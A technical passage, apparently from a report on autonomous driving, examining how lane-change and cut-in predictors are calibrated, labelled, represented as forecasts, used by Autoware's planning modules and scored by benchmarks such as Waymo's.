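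Kılınç and colleagues built a filter of this kind and acknowledge that its independence assumption holds only approximately. They therefore calibrated it with *isotonic regression*, which replaces each output with the frequency of lane changes observed in separate recordings while keeping the outputs in order. For their better version, this cut the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies from 5.6 to 2.2 percentage points. When the uncalibrated filter gave a probability between 20% and 40%, lane changes happened more often than that, so it was not simply overconfident.

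Calibration also depends on how common lane changes are in the data. The test set had equal numbers of cars keeping their lane, moving left and moving right, so two-thirds of the cases were lane changes. Suppose a filter gives an 88% probability of a lane change for some observation, and this is correct for such a test set. On a road where only 5% of the cases are lane changes, the probability for the same observation is just 16%, so a planner that uses the filter's output unchanged will brake far too often.

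### When a lane change starts

Developers train classifiers on recordings in which every moment has a label, so they must decide when each lane change begins. They can't observe when the driver chooses to change lanes, and according to *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data*, the moment when the driver starts to turn the wheel is nearly as hard to find.

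Researchers use various substitutes for a driver's intent. Shi and colleagues date the start of a lane change from an offset of at least 0.2 m, followed by half a second of steady movement in one direction. *Driving Style Recognition Like an Expert Using Semantic Privileged Information* (2025) uses the moment when lateral velocity first exceeds 0.34 m/s. Kılınç and colleagues label a moment "left" or "right" if the car changes lane within a set number of seconds, and do not label a start.

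The choice has a large effect on the lead time that a study reports. Suppose a predictor gives a warning one second after the car begins to move sideways. On the idealised lane change, its lead time would be:

| Event used as the reference | Time after sideways movement begins | Reported lead time |
|---|---|---|
| First sideways movement | 0 s | 1.0 s late |
| Lateral velocity exceeds 0.34 m/s | 1.5 s | 0.5 s early |
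| Offset reaches 0.2 m | 1.5 s | 0.5 s early |
| Side of the car reaches the line | 2.7 s | 1.7 s early |
| Centre of the car crosses the line | 3.8 s | 2.8 s early |

An experiment with people shows the same effect. Quintanar, Izquierdo and colleagues (*The PREVENTION Challenge*, 2020) showed each of 72 participants 30 video clips of real motorway driving and asked them to press a key when they noticed that a marked car was about to change lanes. On average, they pressed it 1.2 seconds after the labelled start of the lane change, but 1.7 seconds before the car was halfway across the line. The researchers concluded that people cannot systematically anticipate lane changes, but the same key presses would look like successful predictions if they were timed against the crossing instead of the start.

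Participants who waited longer were also more accurate. Most errors came from clips in which the car kept its lane, often because it had moved slightly to one side. On average, participants wrongly reported a lane change in 1.85 of the ten lane-keeping clips, compared with 0.6 errors in ten clips of a move to the left and the same number for moves to the right.

A claim to predict a lane change four seconds ahead needs checking against the label that marks when the lane change happens. If the label marks the moment the car's centre crosses the line, an ordinary lane change is already under way for almost all of those four seconds. The predictor may be detecting the movement promptly, which is useful to a planner, but it has not inferred the driver's intent before the car moved.

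### Drivers who change their minds

Most of these classifiers assign one of three labels: keep the lane, change left or change right. *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers* (2025), which compares three types of neural network, uses the same labels. None of them describes a driver who starts to move over and then returns to the original lane.

Kılınç and colleagues label an abandoned lane change "keep", because no lane change takes place. Shi and colleagues count a lane change only if the car ends up entirely inside the new lane and does not move back for one second, which also excludes abandoned attempts. Both rules can miss a real intrusion. A car 1.8 m wide can extend almost 0.9 m over the line before its centre crosses. If the driver then turns back, a label based on the centre is "keep", even though the ego vehicle may have had to brake.

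The label also affects what the classifier can learn. Two movements that begin identically are labelled differently if one driver turns back ("keep") and the other carries on ("left"). A classifier can at best output the share of such movements that end in a crossing. That probability is meaningful, but the planner can't infer from it how far the neighbour will come over before it returns, or how long it will stay there.

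Shi and colleagues give their classifier signs of hesitation, such as a reversal of lateral velocity, a return towards the lane centre, or a gap that opens and then closes. The classifier has no "return" label, so these signs can only make "keep" more likely. To predict a return, developers would have to label abandoned lane changes separately, collect enough of them, and run tests in which neighbours turn back partway.

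### Three studies from 2026

Three recent studies show how much a predictor can achieve in practice. Kılınç and colleagues present a Bayesian filter. Song (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, predicts cut-ins from the choices facing the drivers. Manzour, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction*, connect a predictor to a simulated vehicle and compare the vehicle's behaviour with that of one that only reacts.

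| | Kılınç and colleagues | Song | Manzour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | highD, about 480 cases, two-thirds of them lane changes | highD, 294,514 samples (about 21.5% cut-ins across the dataset) | One type of simulated cut-in, three runs per strategy |
| Lead time | Horizons of 1 to 6 s | Cut-in within 3 s of the end of the opportunity | About 2.5 s before the neighbour crosses the marking |
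| Accuracy | 94.5% at 4 s, averaged over the three labels | 76.4% or 72.1%, depending on the version | Not reported |
| False alarms | 1.7% of lane keepers flagged at 4 s | 49% or 58% of alarms false | Not reported |

The false-alarm figures for the first two studies are not directly comparable. The 1.7% is the share of lane-keeping cars that set off a false alarm, or roughly three of about 160 in the test. The 49% and 58% are the share of alarms that were false.

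Kılınç and colleagues also measured lead time with the alarm threshold set so that 5% of lane-keeping cars triggered a false alarm at some point. The Bayesian filter made little difference when a warning counted as soon as the probability reached the threshold. When the probability had to stay above the threshold until the crossing, the classifier caught more lane changes with the filter than without it, for required lead times up to about three seconds. The filter also switched its prediction between frames about a third less often than a classifier given the same 0.4 seconds of data all at once. A warning that comes and goes can make the vehicle brake and release repeatedly.

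**The game-theoretic model.** Song considers only situations in which a cut-in is tempting: the next lane has a gap of 1.0 to 4.5 seconds, and the speeds of the two cars differ by 0.9 to 8.9 m/s. The model gives a score, or utility, to cutting in and another to staying, and turns them into a probability:

P(cut in) = exp(U_cut-in) / (exp(U_cut-in) + exp(U_stay))

The driver is more likely to choose the option with the higher score, but may still choose the other one. Song uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the weights that best explain the choices drivers made. In a full game, the value of cutting in would depend on whether the driver behind makes room. The main versions give it the same value either way, so that driver's response has no effect and the model becomes a weighted score of the traffic situation.

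In 1,000 such situations, about 215 would end in a cut-in. The more cautious version would detect 52 of them and raise 50 false alarms, while the more sensitive one would detect 105 and raise about 145. A model that always predicted "stay" would never detect a cut-in, yet it would be right 78.5% of the time, about as often as the cautious version and more often than the sensitive one.

These results are much weaker than the filter's, but the task is harder. Every driver in Song's data has an opportunity to cut in, whereas many of the lane keepers in the filter's test may have had no reason to move. Song also describes each vehicle by its position along the road, speed, acceleration and length, but not by its sideways movement. The model therefore gives a rough idea of how well the early cues predict a cut-in on their own.

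Song reports that an older physics-based model had a precision of 4.4%, which makes the new one look more than 11 times better. That comparison is doubtful because, if 21.5% of the test cases were cut-ins, flagging every case would give a precision of 21.5%, and a model with the older one's stated recall of 39% would have a precision of at least about 10%.

A planner should also not use Song's probabilities directly. The training gives extra weight to missed cut-ins, so the model's probabilities are too high by design. The braking threshold from the previous section already accounts for the consequences of a missed cut-in, so a planner that applied it to these probabilities would count those consequences twice.

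In the simulation by Manzour and colleagues, a neighbour comes up behind a slow vehicle and moves into the ego vehicle's lane. The reactive vehicle does not respond to the neighbour until it has entered the lane. The two predictive vehicles treat the neighbour as being in the new lane as soon as they predict the move, and either brake or change lanes themselves.

| | Reactive | Early braking | Early lane change |
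|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | yes | no | no |
| Start of braking or avoidance, before the reactive vehicle's collision | 0.97 s | about 3.5 s | about 3.5 s |
| Peak deceleration before that moment | 6.4 m/s² | 4.4 m/s² | 0.6 m/s² |
| Weighted horizontal acceleration (a comfort measure) | 1.52 m/s² | 1.42 m/s² | 0.53 m/s² |

Early braking prevented the collision but was barely more comfortable by this measure. Changing lanes was much gentler, but it needs a free lane on the other side, so the researchers added a third lane to the road.

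The comparison favours prediction. The reactive vehicle is a weak baseline, since even a simple rule could respond when the neighbour touches the line. Every run also contains a real hazard, as in the Autoware tests, so the tests cannot reveal unnecessary braking. The published figures, from one representative run of each strategy, show how much an extra 2.5 seconds helps when the prediction is right, but not how often it would be right on a road.

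### Sensor noise and driver uncertainty

Position errors also make a neighbour's intent harder to read. In the first 1.7 seconds of the idealised lane change, a car moves 0.3 m sideways. If a tracker shifts its estimate of the car's centre sideways by that much, perhaps because more of the car's side has come into view, a car driving straight can appear to be moving over.

Small offset thresholds are especially prone to false alarms. If wander follows a bell curve with the standard deviation of 0.24 m mentioned earlier, a car is more than 0.2 m off-centre about 40% of the time. With an added tracking error whose standard deviation is 0.2 m, the measured offset exceeds 0.2 m about 52% of the time. A larger threshold, such as the fixed 0.375 m in some reference driver models, gives fewer false alarms but a later warning.

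Tracking error affects lateral velocity more, because the tracker has to compute it from changes in position. With the same tracking error in two independent readings half a second apart, the estimated velocity has a standard deviation of 0.57 m/s, nearly three times the 0.2 m/s that Augustin and colleagues used to separate drift from lane keeping. Averaging over more frames reduces the error but delays the warning.

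Talluri, Madsen and Weidl (2025), in *Enhancing Safety Standards in Automated Systems Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, represent a neighbour's true and measured positions as separate quantities, with possible errors of up to 0.2 m, so that their network can attribute part of a measured drift to sensor error. This matters because the network's lane-change probability is the product of two factors, one of which rises steeply with lateral velocity, from 0.27 at 0.2 m/s to 0.48 at 0.3 m/s and 0.84 at 0.5 m/s. An error of 0.1 m/s can therefore nearly double the probability. In simulation, the network recognised cut-ins at least 1.5 seconds earlier than a simulated human driver, but the tests did not include neighbours that wander within their lane.

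In the Bayesian example, suppose a noisier sensor's tracking errors raise the likelihood of an apparent drift from 0.05 to 0.25 for a wandering car but leave it at 0.6 for a car changing lanes. One drift observation then raises the probability of a lane change from 5% to 11%, instead of 39%. A predictor trained on precise drone recordings and installed unchanged in a car would still calculate 39%.

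If another vehicle briefly disappears from view, the predictor should not treat the space as empty. Kılınç and colleagues found that filling the gap with the last observation worked best. With 80% of the information about surrounding vehicles removed, accuracy four seconds ahead fell only from 94.5% to 94.1%. However, they generally kept the data on the predicted car's own motion and did not test errors in its measured position.

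Better sensors cannot remove the uncertainty about what a driver will do. Song notes that when two situations have nearly identical measurements, one can end in a cut-in and the other not, because drivers differ in mood, attention and willingness to take risks. A planner can often resolve a doubtful measurement by waiting for a few more frames, but uncertainty about the driver can last until the neighbour is well into the lane, and even then the driver may turn back.

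## Representing what a neighbour might do

Even if a predictor estimates a neighbour's intent well, the planner may receive a misleading forecast because the predictor's fixed output format limits what the forecast can represent. If the neighbour is equally likely to keep its lane or cut in, some formats can represent both possibilities, while others can represent only one of them or a blend of the two.

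The examples below use *y*, the sideways distance from the centre line of the ego lane to the neighbour's centre. With lanes 3.5 m wide, y is 3.5 m when the neighbour is centred in its own lane, 1.75 m when its centre is on the lane line, and 0 m when it has finished cutting in. If both cars are 1.8 m wide and the ego vehicle is centred, the neighbour is at least partly in the ego vehicle's path when y is between −1.8 and 1.8 m.

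### A single path

The simplest forecast is one list of future positions, (s(t), y(t)). It gives an exact lateral position at each moment but no estimate of how wrong that position might be.

A predictor that outputs only the most likely path gives the planner no information about the other one. A neural network trained to minimise squared error instead learns to output the average of the possible outcomes, because the average has the smallest expected squared error. If a neighbour is equally likely to move 3.5 m sideways or stay at 0 m, the network outputs 1.75 m, a path along the lane line. *DiffusionDrive* (2025) criticises end-to-end systems that output a single path for ignoring the uncertainty of driving.

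### A path with a covariance matrix

A predictor can add a spread to the path by giving a normal (Gaussian) distribution for each future moment. Its mean is the path, and its covariance matrix is:

Σ = [ σ_s², ρσ_sσ_y ; ρσ_sσ_y, σ_y² ]

Here σ_s is the standard deviation along the lane, σ_y is the standard deviation across it (the lateral uncertainty), and ρ is the correlation between the two errors. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent MCTS for Safety-Critical Coordination in Mixed-Autonomy Roundabouts* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2025) uses this format for human-driven cars. A car-following model supplies the mean, and the covariance depends on the lane, with 2.3 times as much uncertainty in the outer lane as in the inner one.

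The covariance matrix has to line up with the road. Suppose the standard deviation of a neighbour's predicted position is 3 m along the lane and 0.3 m across it. If the predictor has the lane's direction wrong by 5 degrees, some of the longitudinal spread becomes lateral, and the lateral standard deviation σ_y rises to 0.4 m.

A more basic problem is that a normal distribution has only one peak. If the neighbour is equally likely to end at 3.5 m or 0 m, the mean and standard deviation are both 1.75 m, so the forecast peaks on the lane line, where the neighbour is least likely to settle. Adding 0.24 m of ordinary wander around each lane centre raises the standard deviation only to 1.77 m. The resulting normal distribution gives a 22% chance that the neighbour's centre will end within half a metre of the line, when the true chance is close to zero.

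The table fits one normal distribution to the same two outcomes, with wander, for different probabilities of a cut-in.

| True probability of a cut-in | Mean of y | Standard deviation | Chance of being in the ego vehicle's path, according to the fitted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.75 m | 1.77 m | 49% |
| 10% | 3.15 m | 1.08 m | 11% |
| 5% | 3.33 m | 0.80 m | 2.8% |
| 1% | 3.47 m | 0.42 m | 0.004% |

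When a cut-in is likely, the blended forecast predicts the wrong position for the neighbour but gives roughly the right probability of a conflict. When a cut-in has only a 1% chance, the forecast understates the probability of a conflict by a factor of about 240. In the earlier braking example, a 1% chance was enough to justify braking once the gap was short.

### A weighted set of paths

A multimodal prediction keeps the outcomes apart. The predictor outputs several paths, each with a weight, and the weights add up to 100%. If each path also has its own spread, the result is a *Gaussian mixture*. For lateral position:

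p(y) = w₁N(y; μ₁, σ₁²) + w₂N(y; μ₂, σ₂²) + …

N(y; μ, σ²) is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the neighbour is equally likely to stay in its lane or change lanes, the distribution has two narrow peaks at 3.5 m and 0 m, each with a weight of 50%, and almost no probability on the lane line between them.

The format can still leave out important futures. A mixture with one path for staying and one for cutting in doesn't represent a driver who comes halfway over and turns back. The single cut-in path also has to cover every possible start time and speed, which it can do only if its spread is wide enough. And if each vehicle has its own set of paths, the planner can't determine which paths of different vehicles would occur together.

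### Joint samples for several vehicles

Suppose two neighbours want the same gap, exactly one will take it, and each has a 50% chance. A planner that treats the two forecasts as independent calculates a 25% chance that both take the gap and a 25% chance that neither does, although both outcomes are impossible. For this reason, *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* argues for joint predictions in situations such as merges.

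A joint sample is one complete future for all the vehicles. The predictor draws many, and the planner estimates the probability of an event by counting:

P(event) ≈ (samples in which it happens) / (all samples)

Each sample gives every vehicle a definite lateral position, and the spread appears only across samples, so representing rare events takes many samples. *MotionDiffuser* (2023), a predictor that turns random noise into joint futures, draws 256 samples and then groups similar ones. If a cut-in has a 1% probability and the model estimates this correctly, 256 independent samples have a 92% chance of including it at least once. The grouping step must then keep a cluster that may contain only two or three samples.

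### Occupancy grids

An occupancy grid divides the road into cells and gives each cell the probability that some vehicle will cover it at a given time:

O(c, t) = P(a vehicle covers cell c at time t)

In the two-outcome example, the cells in the middle of each lane have a value of 50% and those at the lane line are near zero. The grid can show any shape, including a half-completed lane change, but its lateral precision is limited to the width of a cell.

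The grid also doesn't show how occupancy at one moment relates to occupancy at the next. Suppose a cell in the ego lane has a 50% chance of being occupied at three seconds and again at four seconds. Two different situations could produce these same values. If the same car is there at both times in half of the futures, the chance of meeting a car is 50%. If one car is there at three seconds in half of the futures and another is there at four seconds in the other half, the chance is 100%.

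Some earlier predictors used *Markov chains*, which move probability between a fixed set of states at each time step. Trentin, Artuñedo and colleagues combined them with a Bayesian network that estimates each vehicle's route and its intention to change lanes.

### Reachable sets

A reachable set contains every position that the neighbour could physically reach, given limits on how it can accelerate and steer:

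R(t) = { positions at time t that some permitted sequence of controls produces }

If the neighbour starts with no lateral velocity and its lateral acceleration can't exceed *a*, it can move at most *at*²/2 to either side in time *t*. With a limit of 2 m/s², that is 1 m after one second and 4 m after two. A neighbour centred in its lane could be partly in the ego vehicle's path after 1.3 seconds.

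The reachable set is certain to contain the neighbour as long as the assumed limits on its motion hold. But it doesn't include probabilities, so a car driving steadily in its lane produces the same set as one whose driver is about to cut in. A planner that avoids the whole set can hardly ever drive alongside another car.

Researchers have tried to shrink the set of actions a neighbour might take when the predictor has recently been right and widen it when the predictor has been wrong. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) does this with Trajectron++, an older learned predictor, in a case where a car makes a U-turn in front of an ego vehicle travelling at 21 m/s. Trajectron++ first predicted that the car would stay still or move slowly. With the adjusted set, the ego vehicle detected the danger 52.5 m before the stop line and braked to a stop at 4.2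 m/s². With the raw predictions, it detected the danger only 10.5 m before the line, and stopping in time would have required 21 m/s², more than twice the acceleration of gravity.

Lane changes remain difficult for this approach. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) adds probabilities to the set and compares four versions on the highD recordings. For one example lane change, position accuracy at 6.4 seconds ranged from 24.5% to 37.2%.

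### Autoware's map-based predictor

Autoware's standard predictor outputs a weighted set of paths. Its documentation, *map_based_prediction*, describes the process:

1. Match each vehicle to a lane on the map, using its centre of gravity and heading.
2. Use the map to create reference paths along the lanes it could follow.
3. Assign probabilities to three manoeuvres: following the lane, changing left and changing right.
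4. Draw a smooth path from the vehicle's current position to each reference path, using a fifth-degree polynomial.
5. Give each path a confidence based on the vehicle's position and angle.

The predictor detects a change to the left when all four of these conditions hold:

- The vehicle's centre is closer to the left boundary than to the right one.
- It is less than 1.0 m from the left boundary.
- It is moving towards that boundary.
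- At its present lateral velocity, it will get there in less than 5.0 seconds.

Users can change the limits, but at the default values the distance condition gives little warning. When the centre of a car 1.8 m wide is 1.0 m from the boundary, its side is only 0.1 m away. In the idealised 7.6-second lane change, the car reaches this position 2.6 seconds after it starts moving sideways, and its side reaches the boundary 0.1 seconds later. A truck 2.5 m wide is already 0.25 m over the boundary when its centre comes within 1.0 m of it.

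The predictor calculates lateral velocity from changes in the distance to the boundary, and smooths it with a filter because the result is noisy. The default cutoff is 0.1 Hz. If the filter is a simple first-order one, its time constant is 1.6 seconds, so it responds slowly. In the idealised lane change, the filtered velocity is about 0.33 m/s when the distance condition is met, while the true velocity is 0.72 m/s. Even the lower figure satisfies the five-second condition, so in this example the distance limit decides when detection happens. The documentation nevertheless recommends tuning mainly the time limit. (It also warns that raising either limit slows detection. By the conditions listed above, a higher limit is easier to meet and should make detection faster.)

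The filter has a larger effect when a driver turns back. If a neighbour has been drifting steadily towards the ego lane and suddenly moves away at the same speed, the filtered velocity still points towards the ego lane for another 1.1 seconds.

The lane-following path leads from the neighbour's current position back to the centre of its lane, so forecasting that a drifting car will follow its lane also means forecasting that the drift will end. The lane-change path leads to the centre of the next lane. A setting determines how long either path takes to reach the centre, regardless of how the neighbour behaves. This may be one reason Autoware forecast quick lane changes too slowly in JAIST's tests. By default, the predictor also assumes that the neighbour holds its speed, so it can't predict that a driver will cut in and brake.

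### Where Autoware's confidences come from

The settings are based on limited data. In an earlier version of its *map_based_prediction* documentation, the Autoware Foundation, the non-profit that maintains the software, explains how developers chose the thresholds for a previous detection rule. They aimed to detect a lane change one second before the vehicle crossed the boundary, and plotted 15 cases from a single environment, which the foundation lists as a limitation.

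A still older version, preserved in a copy of *map_based_prediction*, gives a formula for the confidences. For each candidate lane, the predictor combines the vehicle's lateral distance from the lane centre and its difference in angle into one squared distance, *D*. The confidence is 1/*D*, scaled so that the values for all lanes add to 100%. The user supplies the standard deviations that weight the two terms.

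Suppose the vehicle points straight along the road, so only lateral distance counts. When it is 0.75 m from the centre of its own lane, it is 2.75 m from the centre of the ego lane. The squared distances differ by a factor of 13.4, which gives 93% for its own lane and 7% for the ego lane. At 1.0 m the split is 86% to 14%, and at the lane line it is 50% to 50%.

These numbers come from geometry, although they add up like probabilities. The formula doesn't account for how often a car 0.75 m off-centre goes on to change lanes, which might be 7% of the time on one road and 60% on another.

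### Which paths the planner uses

Several of Autoware's planning modules receive the full set of predicted paths but use only some of them. One is the cruise module, which keeps a safe distance from moving vehicles. According to Autoware Foundation's *Obstacle Cruise*, it considers a vehicle outside the ego vehicle's path only if that vehicle's highest-confidence path conflicts with the ego vehicle's path for longer than a set time. The module therefore ignores a predicted cut-in with 49% confidence if another path for the same vehicle has 51%.

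In August 2024 the Autoware developer brkay54 reported that when another vehicle changed lanes, its highest-confidence predicted path stayed in the old lane for a long time, so the ego vehicle began to respond very late. The developer changed the module to check the three most likely paths and to estimate how soon a vehicle approaching sideways would reach the ego vehicle's path. This worked well in the developer's own trials, but the notes don't include a count of unnecessary braking, which both changes could increase. The Autoware Foundation's documentation describes the module's original rule.

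The older confidence formula would cause this kind of delay, because the ego lane becomes the most likely lane only when the neighbour's centre crosses the line. In the running example, waiting that long raised the required deceleration from 1.67 to 4.0 m/s².

The cruise module has a separate rule for one kind of cut-in. If a moving neighbour has a stopped vehicle in front of it, and both are close enough to the ego vehicle's path, the ego vehicle drops back to let the neighbour in. Because the rule responds to the driver's reason for moving over, it can work before the neighbour starts to move sideways. It doesn't help with a driver who changes lanes for another reason.

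Other modules also filter the forecasts. Autoware Foundation's *Out of Lane* describes a module that handles moments when part of the ego vehicle extends beyond its lane and ignores predicted paths below a minimum confidence. ROS Index's *autoware_motion_velocity_obstacle_stop_module* explains that the stop module uses a crossing obstacle's predicted path to compare when the obstacle and the ego vehicle will reach the same area. For the ego vehicle's own lane changes, Autoware Foundation's *Lane Change design* describes a safe-distance check against the predicted vehicles, which continues during the manoeuvre.

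### Learned predictors and end-to-end systems

Autoware also offers a predictor based on SIMPL, a neural network from 2024 that learns from recorded traffic. It outputs six paths of 80 time steps for each vehicle, with a score for each path. According to Autoware Foundation's *autoware_simpl_prediction*, the software by default removes every path that scores below 0.15. The remaining scores may no longer add up to 1, and a vehicle whose paths all score below 0.15 has no predicted path.

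A filter that deletes every predicted path scoring below 0.15 can remove a 30% chance of a cut-in. If the network gives lane keeping a score of 0.70 and splits the remaining 0.30 equally between three slightly different cut-in paths, each scores 0.10 and the filter deletes all three. A safer filter would first add up the scores of paths that end in the same lane. Even then, a 15% limit would be far too high when the gap is short.

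Learned networks have not completely replaced the older approach to prediction, which combines physical motion models with the lanes on the map. WATonomous, a student project at the University of Waterloo, publishes its own driving software with a predictor that works this way and outputs several possible paths. It resembles Autoware's map-based predictor, and ROS Index's *Prediction Module* lists an update to it in August 2026.

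Some newer systems forecast and plan in one network. The Autoware Foundation's *Autoware Diffusion Planner*, first released in 2025, turns random noise into a path for the ego vehicle and predicted paths for its neighbours. The default batch size is 1, so each planning cycle produces one sample. If the model assigns a cut-in a 20% probability and samples accurately, four cycles in five will contain no cut-in. Users can request more samples, but the default temperature of 0.5 halves the initial noise, so the share of samples with a cut-in may not match the probability the model learned.

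Autoware's end-to-end option uses VAD, a network that maps images from six cameras directly to a planned path. Autoware Foundation's *autoware tensorrt vad* describes it as having no separate modules for detection, tracking, prediction or planning. The model still represents uncertainty about neighbours. Its technical description, *tensorrt vad*, lists several predicted trajectories over six time steps as well as the ego vehicle's plans. Developers can therefore inspect and test these forecasts, but the network learned from simulated driving and may be badly calibrated on real roads.

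### Testing the calibration of lateral forecasts

If the spread of a forecast is too narrow, the planner will not allow for cut-ins, and if it is too wide, the planner will keep away from cars that pose no danger. Tas (2023), in *Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Partially Observable Environments*, argues that uncertainty accumulates from the sensors onwards and often makes planners drive too conservatively.

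*Coverage* is the share of real outcomes that fall inside a predicted range. If the predictor gives a 90% range for lateral position three seconds ahead, about 90% of the recorded positions should lie inside it. A test should use several levels. For example, the blended forecast's central 90% range, from about −1.2 m to 4.7 m, contains practically every outcome, but its central 50% range, from about 0.6 m to 2.9 m, contains almost none because the cars end up near 0 m or 3.5 m.

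Testers should also measure coverage separately for lane changes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recorded drifts are cut-ins. A predictor whose range contains 900 of the 950 lane keepers and none of the cut-ins still has 90% overall coverage.

*Likelihood* measures how much probability the forecast placed near the actual outcome. The usual score is −ln p(y), where p(y) is the predicted density at the true position. Lower scores are better. If a neighbour finishes a cut-in at 0 m, the blended forecast has a density of 0.14 per metre there and scores 1.98, while the two-peaked mixture has a density of 0.83 and scores 0.18. Unlike coverage at a single level, this score penalises probability misplaced on the lane line.

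The most direct way to test forecasts used for braking decisions is to group them by their stated probability that the neighbour will enter the ego vehicle's path, and count how often the neighbour does. Checking low probabilities takes many forecasts. Among 1,000 forecasts of 1%, a true rate of 0.5% gives about 5 intrusions and a true rate of 2% gives about 20, a difference usually large enough to tell the two rates apart. Among 100 forecasts, the expected counts are 0.5 and 2, which are so close that the observed count could easily be the same under either rate.

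### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns any predictor's past errors into a range with guaranteed coverage. In its simplest form, for 90% coverage:

1. Set aside *n* recorded cases that the predictor did not train on.
2. For each, calculate the lateral error, which is the absolute difference between the predicted and true positions.
3. Sort the errors and take number 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it *q*.
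4. For a new case, predict a range of y − q to y + q around the forecast.

With 999 cases, q is the 900th smallest error. The new position will fall inside the range at least 90% of the time however poor the predictor is, but a poor predictor produces a wide range.

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the new case and the recorded ones must be equally likely. Traffic can violate this. Successive frames of one encounter are closely related, so 999 frames from a few cars do not count as 999 cases. Drivers on another road may behave differently, and so may drivers around an automated vehicle, as the shorter gaps ahead of Waymo cars suggest. The ego vehicle can also change the outcome by reacting, for example when it slows down and the larger gap tempts a neighbour to move in.

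Some methods widen the range after each miss and narrow it slightly after each success. This can keep the long-run share of misses near a target even when the data are not exchangeable, but the misses may still cluster in the first few cut-ins on an unfamiliar road.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee only holds on average across all cases. Suppose 50 of the 999 recorded cases are cut-ins, the predictor always forecasts lane keeping, and ordinary wander has a standard deviation of 0.24 m. The 90% range is then about 0.47 m to either side, which meets the guarantee but misses every cut-in. Raising the target to 99% widens the range to about 3.7 m on either side, which covers the ego lane, the neighbour's lane and a similar width on the far side.

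Two changes make the method more useful for cut-ins. The first is to rank cases by the density of a mixture forecast instead of by distance, so that the resulting range can consist of two separate bands, one in each lane. The second is to calibrate cut-ins separately. With 49 recorded cut-ins, developers can find the probability that the predictor gave each one before it happened and use the fifth lowest as a threshold. If the planner treats a cut-in as possible whenever its probability reaches that threshold, it will account for at least 90% of future cut-ins, provided they are exchangeable with the recorded ones. However, many ordinary drifts may also reach the threshold.

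### How benchmark scores can hide lateral errors

Most papers on predictors report distance scores instead of calibration. Waymo's motion prediction benchmark defines two common ones, *minADE* and *minFDE*. *minADE* is the average distance between a candidate path and the true path, taken for whichever candidate gives the lowest value. *minFDE* does the same for the final position only. A predictor with six candidates is therefore scored only on its best one, whatever probability it gave that candidate. If the neighbour cuts in, a predictor that gave the cut-in path a 1% probability scores as well as one that gave the same path 90%.

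Waymo's interaction prediction task applies the scores to several vehicles together. All the paths must come from the same joint future, so a predictor cannot combine its best path for one car with an incompatible path for another. The scores still use the best joint future, regardless of the probability the predictor gave it.

The *miss rate* is the share of cases in which no candidate is close enough to the truth. Waymo's lateral limits grow with the length of the forecast. The table gives the limits for vehicles that start at 11 m/s or faster; the limits for slower vehicles are tighter. The last column assumes that the forecast puts the neighbour in the centre of its lane, but the neighbour actually moves towards the ego lane by the full limit.

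| Forecast length | Lateral limit | Share of a 3.5 m lane | Neighbour's true position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.0 m | 29% | side 0.15 m over the line |
| 5 s | 1.8 m | 51% | overlaps the ego vehicle's path by 0.1 m |
| 8 s | 3.0 m | 86% | overlaps the ego vehicle's path by 1.3 m |

A forecast can therefore put a neighbour in the wrong lane at eight seconds and still avoid a miss. Suppose the neighbour begins the idealised lane change three seconds after the forecast. It has moved 0 m sideways at three seconds, 0.42 m at five and 2.8 m at eight, when its centre is 1 m inside the ego lane. A forecast that it would stay centred in its own lane avoids a miss at all three times, provided the longitudinal error is also within its limit.

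An aborted lane change can be even harder to notice. Suppose a neighbour swerves 1.9 m towards the ego lane over two seconds, then returns smoothly to the centre of its own lane by four seconds. At its furthest, it overlaps the ego vehicle's path by 0.2 m. A forecast that it would stay centred is wrong by 0.95 m at three seconds and correct at five and eight, so the forecast never counts as a miss. Its average error over eight seconds is about 0.5 m, and its final error is zero.

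Waymo's benchmark also calculates *mean average precision*, which does use the candidates' confidences. It applies the same distance limits to decide which candidates are right. The score depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would leave it unchanged. It therefore can't show whether candidates given 10% confidence are right 10% of the time.

Averaging errors over a whole dataset further hides those made on lane changes. If 20 of 1,000 cases are lane changes and the average error for the rest is 0.5 m, doubling the lane-change error from 1.5 m to 3.0 m raises the overall average only from 0.52 m to 0.55 m. Schmidt, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *MEAT*, criticise this averaging and propose a way to extract manoeuvres such as lane changes automatically, so that researchers can examine each kind separately.

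A predictor may perform differently on recorded data than in a vehicle, where its inputs come from a live tracker and the planner may use only some of its output. *Pedestrian Motion Prediction Evaluation for Urban Autonomous Driving* notes that researchers seldom test predictors this way, and tests several pedestrian predictors by installing them in Autoware Mini, a smaller driving system. A similar test for cut-ins would need to record the lateral error when the neighbour reaches the lane line, the probability given to the lane it chose, and whether that forecast reached the planner.

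## Choosing a motion before the intent is known

A forecast can include several possible futures, but the ego vehicle can carry out only one motion at a time. In the running example, the ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s while a neighbour 30 m ahead, travelling at 20 m/s, drifts towards its lane. Suppose the predictor gives a 20% chance of a cut-in, and the neighbour's intent will become clear in two seconds.

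Many planners use *model predictive control* (MPC). They compute a motion for the next few seconds, carry out only its first fraction of a second, and then compute a new one from fresh measurements. Each computation solves an optimisation problem of this form:

minimise J(x, u), subject to x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) and no collision

Here *u* is the sequence of steering and braking commands, *x* is the resulting sequence of positions and speeds, and *f* describes how the car moves. The cost *J* adds up penalties for things like hard braking and lost speed. The "no collision" condition is the difficult part because the neighbour's future position is unknown. The table shows how hard the ego vehicle brakes in the first two seconds under six ways of handling this uncertainty, for a likely and an unlikely cut-in.

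| Planning rule | Cut-in 20% likely | Cut-in 0.5% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the most likely future | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| Guard against every reachable future | 5.6 m/s² | 5.6 m/s² |
| Keep the collision probability below 1% | 1.67 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| Limit the average of the worst 10% of outcomes | 1.67 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² |
| Contingency plan | 1.0 m/s² | 0.05 m/s² |
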